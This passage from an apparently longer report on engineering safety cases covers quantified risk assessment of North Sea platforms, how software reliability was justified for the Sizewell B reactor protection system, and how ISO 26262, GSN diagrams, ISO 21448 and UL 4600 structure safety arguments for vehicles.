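| 12 | Complex | 1980 | 28 | 11 | 4.8 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 13 | Steel platform | 1978 | 214 | 22 | 5.2 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

HSE's totals are 4 deaths a year before the work and 1.19 after it, a fall of about 70 percent. (The figures in its table add up to 3.96 and 1.12, but the difference is too small to matter.) By HSE's count, 82 percent of the fall came from three old platforms, numbers 2, 9 and 13, which had many people on board and all their equipment on one structure. The old complexes, such as number 8, had much less risk to remove. Surprisingly, the operator of number 4 expected to cut its risk by more than half, even though it started up only in 1993 and its designers had probably known that the regulations were coming.

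Number 7 had the highest individual risk in the table, about 1 death a year for every 190 workers, and its operator did not expect to reduce it. HSE generally treated an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should face. Seven of the 13 installations exceeded that limit before the remedial work, and only number 7 would still exceed it afterwards. Number 7 hardly affects the total because only seven people worked there. An operator who looked only at the total would spend its money on the big platforms and might overlook the risk to those seven people.

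HSE did not explain why the figure stayed the same. It defined individual risk for somebody exposed continuously, but crews usually visited such platforms only for maintenance or repairs, so the figure may greatly overstate a visiting worker's risk. Amoco's safety manager suspected that most of the danger at small platforms came from the helicopter flights. If that was true here, changes to the platform would have done little to reduce the risk.

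### Predictions that nobody had tested

All the "after" figures are predictions rather than observed reductions in deaths. The operators and their contractors had calculated what the risk would be once they finished the work, much of which was still incomplete.

HSE argued that the comparison was still useful because many of the errors would cancel out. This is partly right. If an operator assumed twice as many gas leaks as really happen, both its figures will be too high, but the percentage fall may be about right. The errors do not cancel if the operator overestimated the benefit of the remedial work. If it expects a new fire wall to stop nine fires in ten and the wall stops only half of them, only the second figure is wrong. Operators also had a reason to be optimistic, since they needed the second figure to look acceptable.

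The first total looks too high for the industry as a whole when compared with experience. The 13 installations employed 2,254 people, about 8 percent of the offshore workforce. If the rest faced the same risk, about 50 people would have died each year, equal to a Piper Alpha every three or four years. British waters had seen one disaster of that size in about thirty years. So the 13 installations were more dangerous than average, or the operators had overestimated the risk, or both. HSE acknowledged that it had not tested whether the installations were typical. It had chosen them because their safety cases contained the numbers it needed.

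The regulations caused only part of the fall. The three old platforms were undergoing major modifications partly for commercial reasons, and some of the reductions came from reorganising the processing equipment. Other laws and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha also helped. HSE acknowledged all this and did not try to estimate how much each factor contributed.

### Whether the numbers were worth having

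In early 1995, researchers from the University of Aberdeen interviewed 78 managers and board members at 25 offshore companies for the same evaluation. On the whole, the interviewees liked QRA. It had helped them rank risks, plan maintenance better and find some risks they hadn't known about. Some companies had used it to get rid of expensive procedures that did little good.

The doubts were mostly about the totals. Some managers saw little value in a single figure for expected deaths. Others found it hard to accept a result that contradicted their own technical knowledge and experience. Three Mile Island is a reason for caution about relying on experience, even that of managers who knew their platforms. Rasmussen had identified small leaks as a danger in his calculation, while the experienced people at the Commission were concentrating on other things. A surprising result can come from a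 bad assumption or from a danger that everybody has got used to, and the only way to find out which is to trace the result back through the calculation.

The total risk figure was difficult to trace back when the company had not calculated it. Most companies had hired contractors for the QRA, often because they lacked the expertise. Many later relied on contractors less, partly because their own specialists knew the business better and were still there to answer questions after handing in a report. Most offshore workers could not follow the calculations, which made it harder to involve them in the safety case.

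HSE listed ship collisions as an area where the models and data might be inadequate. Its inspectors also found "fundamental flaws" in the QRA for a jack-up drilling rig, a mobile rig that stands on the seabed on long legs. The owner had to identify more hazards, redo much of the calculation and resubmit parts of the safety case. The 13 installations in the table include no jack-up rigs, so they may come from the part of the industry that was better at QRA.

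Lewis and colleagues had advised using the method mainly to compare accidents and set priorities, and relying on absolute figures only where the data were good. This is sensible, but poor data on even one type of accident can make the ranking wrong. Suppose an operator ranks gas leaks above ship collisions. If the estimate for leaks rests on hundreds of recorded leaks and the one for collisions is a guess that might be ten times too low, collisions could be the greater risk. The operator should then find out more about collisions before it spends all its money on leaks.

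The worst use of a total is as proof that an installation is safe. A figure such as 1.19 deaths a year looks far more exact than "we think the refuge is probably good enough", even if half of its inputs were guesses. Lewis and colleagues found that people had already misused the American study in this way. Its summary, which politicians and the public were most likely to read, compared reactor accidents with meteorite strikes and did not emphasise the uncertainty enough.

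### The accident nobody listed

An accident that the analysts leave out adds nothing to the total risk, which makes the installation look safer. The error bars do not account for the missing accident, because analysts calculate them from their uncertainty about the accidents they have listed.

Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove its list was complete. Its best argument was that a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only if the fuel melts. The team could therefore start from melted fuel and work out what might cause it, which is easier than imagining everything that could go wrong. An offshore analyst has no single starting point, because people on a platform can die in a fire, a helicopter crash, a collision or the collapse of the structure.

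Lewis and colleagues pointed out that analysts leave out thousands of accidents because each seems too unlikely to matter. Analysts can check that decision by roughly estimating what those accidents add up to, but they cannot do this for accidents they have not thought of. By 1978 nobody had found a new type of accident that would double the study's total, but some of the reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that a core melt was far less likely than experience had already established.

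Fire was nearly such an omission. Rasmussen's team had judged, without calculating the risk, that electrical fires were unlikely to matter much. In March 1975, while the team was finishing its report, a fire burned through the cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and disabled many of its safety systems. This prompted the team to do the calculation, which showed that fires like this one might melt a core about once in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth as often as all the other causes combined. The team concluded that this was within its margin of error and that its original judgement had been sound, but the reviewers were not convinced.

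Accidents are usually too rare to show quickly what a risk calculation has left out. If analysts put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 a year but overlook an accident with a chance of 1 in 2,000, the true risk is 11 times what they calculated. Even so, 100 reactors would run for about 18 years, on average, before the first core melt. A single oil platform with an undiscovered 1 in 50 chance of disaster each year would still have a two in three chance of getting through 20 years without one, so a clean record would not show that a low calculated risk was correct.

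## Claiming a reliability that testing could not show: software at Sizewell B

A clean set of tests, like a clean accident record, is weak evidence that a system will almost never fail. Nuclear Electric faced this problem with the protection system for Sizewell B, which it was building in the early 1990s. The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that the station was the first in Britain to have a computerised primary safety system. Nuclear Electric therefore had no earlier British safety case of this kind to copy.

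### Two systems to stop one reactor

A protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure. If they go outside set limits, it shuts the reactor down and starts emergency equipment. Sizewell B has two such systems. When an MP suggested in 1989 that the reactor's safety would depend solely on computers, the minister answered that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system uses fixed wiring, so it gave the station the kind of diverse backup that inspectors were demanding for the Magnox reactors.

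Each system has four channels, and at least two must signal for a shutdown to trigger one (Betts and Welbourne, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, 1992). This protects well against broken hardware, because the system fails only if three or more channels are out of action at once. If each channel has a 1 percent chance of being out and they fail independently, the chance of that is about 4 in a million.

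But the four primary channels ran identical software. If the program mishandles some combination of readings, all four copies do so at once, and the voting doesn't help. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) makes this point. It is the report of a study group set up by the official advisory committee on nuclear safety. A Nuclear Electric manager sat on the group and a nuclear inspector attended as an observer, so the group knew the project well.

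### Why the software needed a number

Nuclear Electric had to include the software in its risk calculation because almost every event tree for a reactor branches on whether the protection works. The analysts needed the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protection system fails to act when needed. The safety case relied on figures of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary.

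In a made-up example using these figures, a fault happens once a year and the two systems fail independently, so both will fail to stop it about once in 10 million years. Only the primary system protects against a much rarer fault, expected once in 10,000 years, and it will also fail to stop that fault about once in 10 million years. If the software really fails once in 100 demands, both kinds of accident become ten times as likely.

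Littlewood and colleagues explain that the probability of a software failure reflects uncertainty about which inputs the reactor will produce and which of those the program will get wrong. If engineers knew which inputs caused it to fail, they would correct the program. Software doesn't wear out, and a program that fails on one set of inputs and timings will fail on them every time until somebody corrects it.

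Software also makes each successful test less informative. If a swing holds 120 kilograms, that is evidence that it will hold any lighter load. But a program that responds correctly at 300 and 320 degrees may still fail at 310, because a single wrong instruction can affect only a narrow range of values.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a system fails on one demand in ten. It has a 90 percent chance of passing one test, an 81 percent chance of passing two, and about a 1 percent chance of passing 44 in a row. An engineer who sees 44 successes and no failures can therefore say with 99 percent confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in ten.

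In general, a system that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a confidence of *C*, that probability has to fall to 1 − *C*, which gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

The 99 percent confidence means that a system no better than the claim would have had at most a 1 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that this particular system has a 99 percent chance of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before testing.

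Tests of the Sizewell B software took about five minutes on average. The table shows how many tests are needed for 99 percent confidence and how long one set of equipment would take to run them without a break.

| Claimed chance of failure | Tests needed, with no failures | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 1.6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
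| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |

Each tenfold improvement in the claimed reliability takes ten times as many tests. Littlewood and colleagues thought that engineers might be able to justify about 1 in 10,000 by testing, at considerable expense, but that claims orders of magnitude better were completely infeasible. Relying on operating experience would be much slower, since a reactor that needed its protection system ten times a year would take 460 years to produce 4,600 demands.

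These figures assume no failures. If the system fails once and the engineers leave the fault in place, they need about 6,600 tests in total to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. If they correct the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, should start counting again.

### How the count can mislead

The formula assumes that the tests include the kinds of demands the reactor will make, in the same proportions. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that it is not enough for a simulator to produce inputs that the plant could have produced. Suppose one kind of fault makes up 10 percent of real demands but only 1 percent of the tests. If the program's errors all concern that kind of fault, 4,600 clean tests support a claim of only about one failure in 100 demands. The right proportions are hard to know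 because some of the faults that matter most have never happened.

The tests also have to be independent. If engineers take 100 simulated accidents and run each one 46 times with tiny changes, they have 4,600 results but may have learned little more than they would from 100 tests. If they restart the computer before every test, they will never see an error that appears only after the program has been running for months.

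Engineers also have to judge every test result correctly. If their checking method misses half of all failures, 4,600 tests with no detected failures support a failure probability of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. With thousands of tests, they need another program to work out the right answers, and that program may contain the same misunderstanding of the specification as the software being tested.

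The software on test must be the software that protects the reactor. According to Littlewood and colleagues, nobody could approve changes to the protection software at the Darlington nuclear station in Canada after commissioning, because it was not feasible to show that a change would do no harm. The hardware on test matters too. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022) report in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* that Nuclear Electric's tests used only one of the four sets of hardware. They show that this makes no difference to the count when every set runs the same program, but their calculation assumes that the voting between the sets works.

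Finally, the plant may do something that nobody included in the tests. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because it reused software from Ariane 4 and met conditions during launch that Ariane 4 had never met. Tests based on Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, however many were run.

### What the inspectors asked for instead

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate did not think that anyone could prove the reliability of such software by analysis, or that any method of measuring it by testing was sufficiently proven. Nuclear Electric planned to load fuel in December 1993, but the inspectorate would not allow this until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard (1990)). *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright (1992)), two inspectors' account of the assessment, describes the "special case procedure" that the inspectorate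 developed as another way to decide.

The procedure combines several lines of argument, so a weakness in one need not invalidate the whole case. In 1991 a minister said the inspectors wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards (Hansard). In practice the operator had to trace every design feature to a requirement, follow international standards, control later changes, and have people independent of the supplier examine the finished product.

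The inspectorate judged in 1991 that software meeting all of this could be treated as failing less than once in 10,000 demands. It did not think anyone could practicably demonstrate 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and colleagues stress that any shortfall against the procedure weakened the case for 1 in 10,000. The safety case for Sizewell B finally relied on a figure of 1 in 1,000.

### Checking code that was already finished

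Westinghouse, the American company that supplied the primary system, had written its requirements in structured English with logic diagrams, and most of the code in the language PL/M-86. Nuclear Electric then commissioned an analysis that *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) calls "retrospective". Like Scania's engineers with their fuel gauge, the analysts were building evidence for a system that already existed.

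Static analysis means examining a program without running it. The analysts used a tool called MALPAS to help them work out mathematically what a piece of code does and compare that with its specification. Suppose the specification requires a shutdown above a certain pressure, but the programmer has written "at least" instead of "more than", or has used the wrong sensor. A tester might never try a value that exposes the error, but an analyst can compare the code with the specification for all values at once.

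The method also has limits. An analyst can show that the code matches the specification, but the specification may be wrong. Tools like MALPAS could handle only a restricted set of programming features, and somebody often had to translate the code first, which was slow and could introduce errors. The tools also worked poorly on programs that do several things at once. The analysts read source code, but the reactor depends on what is stored in its memory chips. Ward cites Nuclear Electric's work on showing that the two were equivalent.

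Nuclear Electric also arranged dynamic testing, which means running the software and watching what it does. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a plan to do this on a representative set of equipment in the second half of 1992, using a test harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates to feed simulated signals into the system and record the response.

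Littlewood and colleagues estimate that the purchaser's own evaluation of the software took about as much effort as the developer's work. In defence projects, by comparison, independent assessment might cost a few percent of the development budget. The Sizewell B assessors used different techniques from Westinghouse and generated new evidence, so their work became a line of argument in the safety case as well as a check on it. Littlewood and colleagues also cite data from Sizewell as evidence that experts reading code can be very effective at finding faults.

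They called the work "very expensive" for each safety function, given the "rather modest" reliability that resulted. In 1998 they were still urging everyone involved to record the experience in as much detail as possible before people forgot it.

### What the critics wanted

The doubts became public well before the reactor started up. In June 1992 the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety formally raised concerns that such complex software would contain undetected design faults, and that the secondary system did not cover every fault. The inspectorate had asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the secondary system as a "prudent" measure. The company denied that the system was inadequate.

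In January 1993 the British Computer Society sent the inspectorate an open letter with seven recommendations. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie (1993)) reports that the society thought it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. The society also found gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Roy White, who managed control and instrumentation at Sizewell, replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. That month a minister told Parliament that officials had answered about 300 pre-printed postcards on the subject (Hansard (1993)).

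By March the inspectorate had concluded that it was already looking into every safety issue the society had raised, and Nuclear Electric had decided that the primary system needed no changes (Hansard (1993)).

White was right that a claim of 1 in 1,000 allows for some errors. But the society was complaining that nobody could be sure how good the program was, and that for the rarest faults there was no second automatic system to make up for a mistake. The society could make this complaint without showing that the program was bad. The inspectorate's suggestion to extend the hard-wired system was sensible because it would have reduced the consequences of being wrong about the software, without anyone having to settle how reliable the software was.

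### Sixteen days of testing

The assessors, including the inspectorate, eventually agreed that the software was reliable enough for its part of the safety case. They based this on the quality of the development work, the analysis of the finished product and the dynamic tests. Others wanted Nuclear Electric to run a further set of tests that matched real demands statistically, so that it could calculate the probability of failure directly. (Bishop and Povyakalo describe the tests that Nuclear Electric did run as statistical. The study group's account suggests that they were not representative enough to settle the matter.)

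The critics wanted more confidence in the figure of 1 in 1,000, not a better figure. Littlewood and colleagues could find no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. ALARP was little help because it concerns reducing risk, and a test that finds no faults gives people more reason to believe the safety case without making the reactor any safer.

At five minutes each, 4,600 tests would have taken 16 days, a short time compared with the years spent building the reactor. Most of the effort would have gone into developing a simulator that produced each kind of fault in the right proportions and finding a reliable way to judge the results. That could have been a lot of work, but it would have produced direct evidence for a number that otherwise depended on expert judgement. There is no accepted formula for turning a good development process, a mathematical analysis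 and some successful tests into "1 in 1,000", yet analysts multiply that figure in the risk calculation just as they would a failure rate based on thousands of real pumps.

Littlewood, who chaired the study group, was a professor at City University's Centre for Software Reliability, so he may have been inclined to favour measurement. But the group recommended that future cases use measured reliability as one source of evidence among others. A research report for ONR later concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

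### The British limit

ONR still uses the limit from 1991. Its guidance to inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), gave 1 in 10,000 as the best figure that anyone could justifiably claim for computer-based safety systems. The 2023 issue, which was due for review in December 2026, keeps that figure for any single system but allows a better one if software engineering improves enough to support it.

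An operator has to justify a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If its case is not robust, inspectors should generally limit the claim to about 3 failures in 10 demands, which would provide very little protection. To claim greater reliability than that, the operator has to provide two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means showing that the supplier specified, designed and tested the system well. "Independent confidence building" means having people unconnected with the supplier examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. If they find many faults, the operator has to correct them, check the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

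The guidance now calls statistical testing "highly recommended" and gives 46,000 tests without a failure as the number needed to show a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99 percent confidence. The people who wanted more testing at Sizewell B have won much of the argument, although ONR still expects the case to rest mainly on other kinds of evidence.

Operators cannot easily overcome the limit by adding a second computer, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and colleagues suggest assuming that adding a second, different program improves reliability only about tenfold. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands would then fail together once in 10,000, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. For the most important safety functions, ONR expects at least one of the diverse systems to work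 without a computer.

The limit applies to what an operator can show in advance, and the software may be much more reliable than that. Littlewood and colleagues note that aircraft software has run for many years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. The American aircraft industry aims for less than one failure caused by a design error in a billion hours of flight. It justifies that target at first through sound engineering and good process, and calculates the actual rate only after a large fleet has flown for long enough. A British reactor operator cannot do the same, because its inspectors want a defensible figure before the first start-up and its protection system may be called on only a few times a year.

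The operator of Hinkley Point C, the next British nuclear station, is using much the same methods as at Sizewell B. When ONR assessed the station's reactor design, the UK EPR, it looked for justification of revised reliability figures for the protection systems, both separately and in combination. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* describes the planned use of MALPAS there as the tool's biggest formal proof yet.

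### A Chinese reactor's control platform

The UK HPR1000 was a pressurised water reactor that the Chinese state company CGN, its partner General Nuclear International and the French company EDF proposed for Britain. ONR put the design through a generic design assessment, which decides whether a design could be acceptable before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. The assessment started in 2017, more than two decades after Sizewell B began generating, so the applicants could draw on well-established British guidance.

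Even so, ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Control and Instrumentation for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) records "significant shortfalls" in production excellence for FirmSys, one of the computer platforms for the reactor's control and protection systems. The applicants had found these shortfalls themselves by comparing the platform with what ONR expects of safety class 1, the most demanding class. ONR also found that the requirements for all the control platforms and systems were unclear and hard to trace. Dardar and colleagues had found the same kind of gap at Scania.

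A shortfall in production excellence means that the developer did not follow, or could not show that it had followed, the practices that would justify a strong claim. It does not mean that the software would fail. The shortfall is difficult to repair afterwards, because a company can write a missing document but cannot change how the software was developed. ONR's guidance allows operators to compensate with extra analysis and testing aimed at each weakness, but they cannot also count that work as independent confidence building. A poor development record therefore makes the rest of the case more expensive.

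ONR accepted the applicants' programme for dealing with the shortfalls and recommended approving the design from a control and instrumentation point of view. This was reasonable at that stage, since no UK HPR1000 was running in Britain and design approval would not allow anyone to start one. The secondary protection system would also use hardware instead of software, which ONR considered different enough from the computer-based systems. But the inspector left 24 findings for a future operator to resolve and said the safety justification of the platforms and systems still needed significant further work.

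## Linking evidence to the claim: what ISO 26262 left open

British nuclear inspectors expect an operator to explain why its evidence shows that the system is safe, and they can refuse consent if the operator does not. A car maker working to ISO 26262 has no inspector to satisfy. For several years after the standard came out, engineers disagreed about whether it required such an explanation. Many companies collected the required work products and treated them as the safety case.

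### Drawing an argument

Engineers often draw the explanation as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York created in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineers' group, sets out the current rules. The diagram has the main claim at the top, the smaller claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. The table shows how an engineer might draw a made-up argument for a truck's low-fuel warning lamp.

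| Symbol | What it contains | Fuel lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle at the top | The main claim, called a goal | The low-fuel warning is acceptably safe |
| Rounded box | Context, the setting in which the claim applies | One model of truck, on public roads |
| Parallelogram | Strategy, how the smaller claims support the main one | Consider each way a driver could run out of fuel without warning |
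| Rectangles below | Smaller claims | A: The lamp lights when the measured level falls below 10 percent. B: If the sensor signal is faulty, the dashboard shows an error. |
| Circles | References to evidence | For A, a test report. For B, a test in which engineers disconnected the sensor. |
| Oval marked "A" | An assumption, with no evidence offered | The driver looks at the dashboard |

Solid-headed arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context and assumptions. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as unfinished.

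A circle may contain only the name of a piece of evidence, such as "lamp test report". The writer has to put what they think the report proves in a rectangle, where a reader can question it. In ordinary prose, a sentence like "testing confirmed that the warning is safe" can easily hide a large step in the reasoning.

The SCSC standard warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. Someone also has to keep the diagram up to date. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, explains that GSN makes it easier to see which claims to check again after a change to the system, but an expert still has to decide whether they hold.

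### A lamp that passes every test

The lamp argument does not account for sensor error. Suppose the truck has a 400-litre tank and burns 30 litres every 100 kilometres. When the lamp lights at 10 percent, the driver should have 40 litres left, enough for about 130 kilometres. But if the sensor can read too high by up to 8 percent of the tank, or 32 litres, the driver may have only 8 litres left, enough for 27 kilometres.

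The lamp still passes its test, because the requirement concerns the measured level. The engineers can trace the requirement to the code and the code to the test report, and every link is correct. But nobody has explained why 10 percent is enough. Whether it is enough depends on the sensor's accuracy, the truck's fuel consumption, the distance between filling stations and how soon drivers react to a warning lamp.

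The argument is missing another smaller claim, that a driver who sees the lamp come on has enough fuel to reach a filling station or a safe place to stop. A reader has a fair chance of noticing this gap in the diagram but would probably miss it in a spreadsheet of requirements and test results, because every row has a tick.

### Following the process and making a safe product

A safety case under ISO 26262 needs both a process argument, that competent people followed the required steps with suitable methods, and a product argument, that the system itself behaves safely.

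In their study of Scania's fuel gauge, Dardar and colleagues diagrammed both a process argument and a product argument for the hazard analysis. They split the process argument by the people involved and the steps they took, and supported the product argument directly with evidence. The same three pieces of evidence appear in both diagrams. A hazard analysis can support both arguments because its existence shows that somebody carried out the step, and its contents help show that the risk is under control.

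These two uses are easy to confuse. A hazard analysis that missed the worst hazard is still evidence that someone did a hazard analysis, so an auditor checking the process could pass it even if the product is dangerous.

Dardar and colleagues wanted both product and process arguments, although they thought product arguments might look more important at first, since the driver cares how the truck behaves and not how Scania developed it. Process evidence supports the claim indirectly, by making the tests and analyses more credible. A clean test report, for example, is weak evidence if an untrained engineer tested last year's version of the software.

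Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, described a "large inductive gap" between showing that developers followed a good software process and showing that the software is good enough. They proposed closing it with an explicit argument about the software itself. The Sizewell B assessors had faced much the same gap when they had to infer a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from the quality of the development work.

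Some of the first advice for car makers appeared just before the standard, in *ISO 26262 safety cases* (2011). Palin, Ward and colleagues noted that the industry had never been formally required to produce an explicit safety case. Its implicit case was that vehicles complied with many regulations and standards. They offered reusable GSN patterns covering all parts of ISO 26262, based on their work on real vehicle projects, but left the patterns blank for confidentiality. A blank pattern helps an engineer remember which claims to make but cannot supply the reasons for believing them, which differ from one vehicle to the next.

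### An electric car among pedestrians

Two years later, nine engineers and researchers, most from vehicle makers, suppliers and consultancies, took up those reasons in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013). They pointed out that every system built to the standard shares one implicit argument, with four levels of claim: safety goals, functional safety requirements, technical safety requirements, and detailed hardware and software requirements. The requirements for Scania's fuel gauge follow the same chain.

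ISO 26262 specifies documents and tests for each level. Birch and colleagues thought the difficult part was explaining why meeting the claims at one level is enough to establish the claim above. They called this explanation the product-specific safety rationale and identified five places that need it. The standard gave no practical guidance on developing or reviewing the argument, and did not describe how an assessor should judge it.

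Birch and colleagues' case study was an electric car that might accelerate by itself while the driver was manoeuvring slowly among pedestrians. The safety goal was that the car must not exceed the acceleration the driver asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. Engineers can test precisely whether a car meets this goal, but an assessor could fairly ask why meeting it makes the car safe. They say companies did not typically write down the answer.

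Taken literally, the goal allows an unwanted acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared to continue indefinitely. If the driver brakes after one second, the car has gone 0.7 metres further than intended. After two seconds it has gone 2.8 metres further, enough to reach a pedestrian standing two metres away. The goal therefore protects people only if drivers react in time.

Birch and colleagues made this part of the argument explicit by arguing that, below the limit, a driver can slow down and stop before hitting anybody. In the standard's terms, the car remains easy enough to control that the fault needs no special safety requirements. The assessor can challenge this specific claim, and supporting it takes evidence about drivers as well as motors.

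They then explained how the design would meet the goal. The controller compares readings from two independent sensors on the accelerator pedal, and checks that the turning force it requests from the motor matches the pedal's position. The inverter, which feeds power to the motor, checks that the power it supplies matches the request. If any check fails, the electronics limit the motor's output. This argument depends on a further claim, that excessive force from the motor is the only way the system could break the safety goal.

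### What manufacturers, suppliers and assessors found

Birch and colleagues reported that a manufacturer would typically receive a long list of requirements and documents from its supplier. The requirements might be traceable to the safety goals, but the manufacturer had little basis for judging whether they achieved those goals. It had to find out through long question-and-answer sessions, and often learned that engineers knew the reasoning but had not written it down. The sessions also uncovered unwritten assumptions that should have become safety requirements.

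A supplier might design an engine control system years before it had a customer, so it had to guess which hazards the finished vehicle would have. If the supplier wrote those guesses into its argument, the manufacturer could check them later. If the supplier left them out, each company might think the other had dealt with the hazard.

The first assessments under the standard covered only work products and processes. Assessors searched documents and interviewed people to find reasoning that nobody had recorded. Birch and colleagues recommended reviewing the argument in stages, starting with the safety goals before engineers designed the rest, because a weak goal is much cheaper to fix then.

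They also described bad safety cases. Some were bulky documents that mostly restated the standard's requirements. Others repeated information available elsewhere, or used a GSN diagram where a table would have been clearer.

The paper gives no counts of projects or faults, and its case study covers only the top of the argument and omits technical details for confidentiality. It is therefore better evidence that the problem existed than of how common it was. But manufacturers, suppliers and assessors had all found the same explanations missing. Doerr and Stuermer were still complaining in *Managing an ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2016) that the standard lacked instructions for developing the case or evaluating its argument.

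### Did the standard ask for an argument?

In February 2014 two engineers argued on a mailing list about whether ISO 26262 required a safety argument. Their exchange is preserved below a reply from a Volvo safety engineer, Bridal (2014), in *Safety Case Standards and Experience*. René Senden said that the standard prescribed a set of work products, that this set was the safety case, and that nobody had to write a safety argument. Patrick Graydon, a researcher at Mälardalen University, replied that the standard defines a safety case as an "argument", so a company that did not produce an argument was not complying.

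Graydon's reading of the text was better, but Senden's was easy to reach. The clause requiring companies to produce a safety case said it should "progressively compile the work products", so an engineer who went straight to that clause would start compiling them. The clearest explanation of a safety case's purpose was in Part 10, which contains guidance rather than requirements.

The second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, explicitly requires the safety case to be based on an argument, according to David Ward (2019) in *MISRA publishes Guidelines for Automotive Safety Arguments*. The MISRA guidelines he announces explain how to write such an argument and suggest suitable evidence.

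The habit continued after the ambiguity was resolved. In slides from 2025, the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA still listed "tick box" mentalities among the industry's problems. This is one company's opinion, but it is plausible, because a project manager can count finished documents more easily than measure how good an explanation is.

### When nothing has broken

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, so even a perfect argument under the standard leaves out a large group of accidents. Suppose a car's automatic emergency braking system classifies a person in a dark coat at dusk as a shadow, and the car hits them. The standard doesn't cover this accident, because the camera was working and the software ran as programmed.

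In 2014, Bridal reminded the mailing list that a complete safety case must also consider other aspects of safety. *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework* (Rivett, 2018) objected that the required argument addressed only software and electronic hardware, although many vehicle systems also have mechanical parts. *Product Integrity Assurance Argument Framework for Vehicle Autonomy* (Ward, Birch and Cousen, 2017) concluded that increasing autonomy raised questions beyond the standard's scope.

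The industry responded with a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It deals with two kinds of "functional insufficiencies". The specification may be inadequate, for example because nobody decided what the car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light, or the sensors and software may not perform well enough, as with the dark coat. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse and remote staff whose instructions affect the car. Malfunctions remain under ISO 26262, so a manufacturer needs both standards.

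Functional insufficiencies are harder to list than malfunctions, which engineers can find by working through a system's functions one by one, as Scania did with its fuel gauge. To find functional insufficiencies, engineers have to think of everything a car might meet on the road, including combinations of weather, traffic and human behaviour that nobody has recorded. They also have no single starting point like the melted fuel that Rasmussen's team began with.

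### A standard for cars without drivers

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were both developed around cars with drivers. In 2020 the American safety organisation UL published UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case built from explicit claims and gives long lists of prompts, which are topics the writers should consider. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who helped lead its development, said this approach gave UL the flexibility to help ensure safety without holding back a fast-changing technology.

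The third edition came out in March 2023 and added driverless trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls its requirements necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, and expects design teams to add to the prompts. This is sensible, because a team that treats the prompts as complete will be using them as another checklist.

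Nobody is responsible for the safety of the whole journey. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) sets out a GSN argument for personal road transport with three main claims, about the vehicle, its occupants, and the roads and services around it. MISRA warns that all three can be true while the overall claim is false, because each organisation may have wrongly assumed something about another's work. For example, a car's designers might rely on clear lane markings, while the highway authority assumes that every car has a driver who can manage without them. MISRA thinks it unlikely that anyone will take charge of the overall argument, so it wants organisations to publish their important assumptions.

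ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are both being revised. HORIBA MIRA expected the third edition of ISO 26262 in late 2027, but Omnex (2026), a training and consulting company, now gives the second quarter of 2028. The new edition will probably still cover only malfunctions and exclude a system's normal performance, since a working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* does so. Part 10 is also still guidance in ISO's draft. The second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO's project listing.

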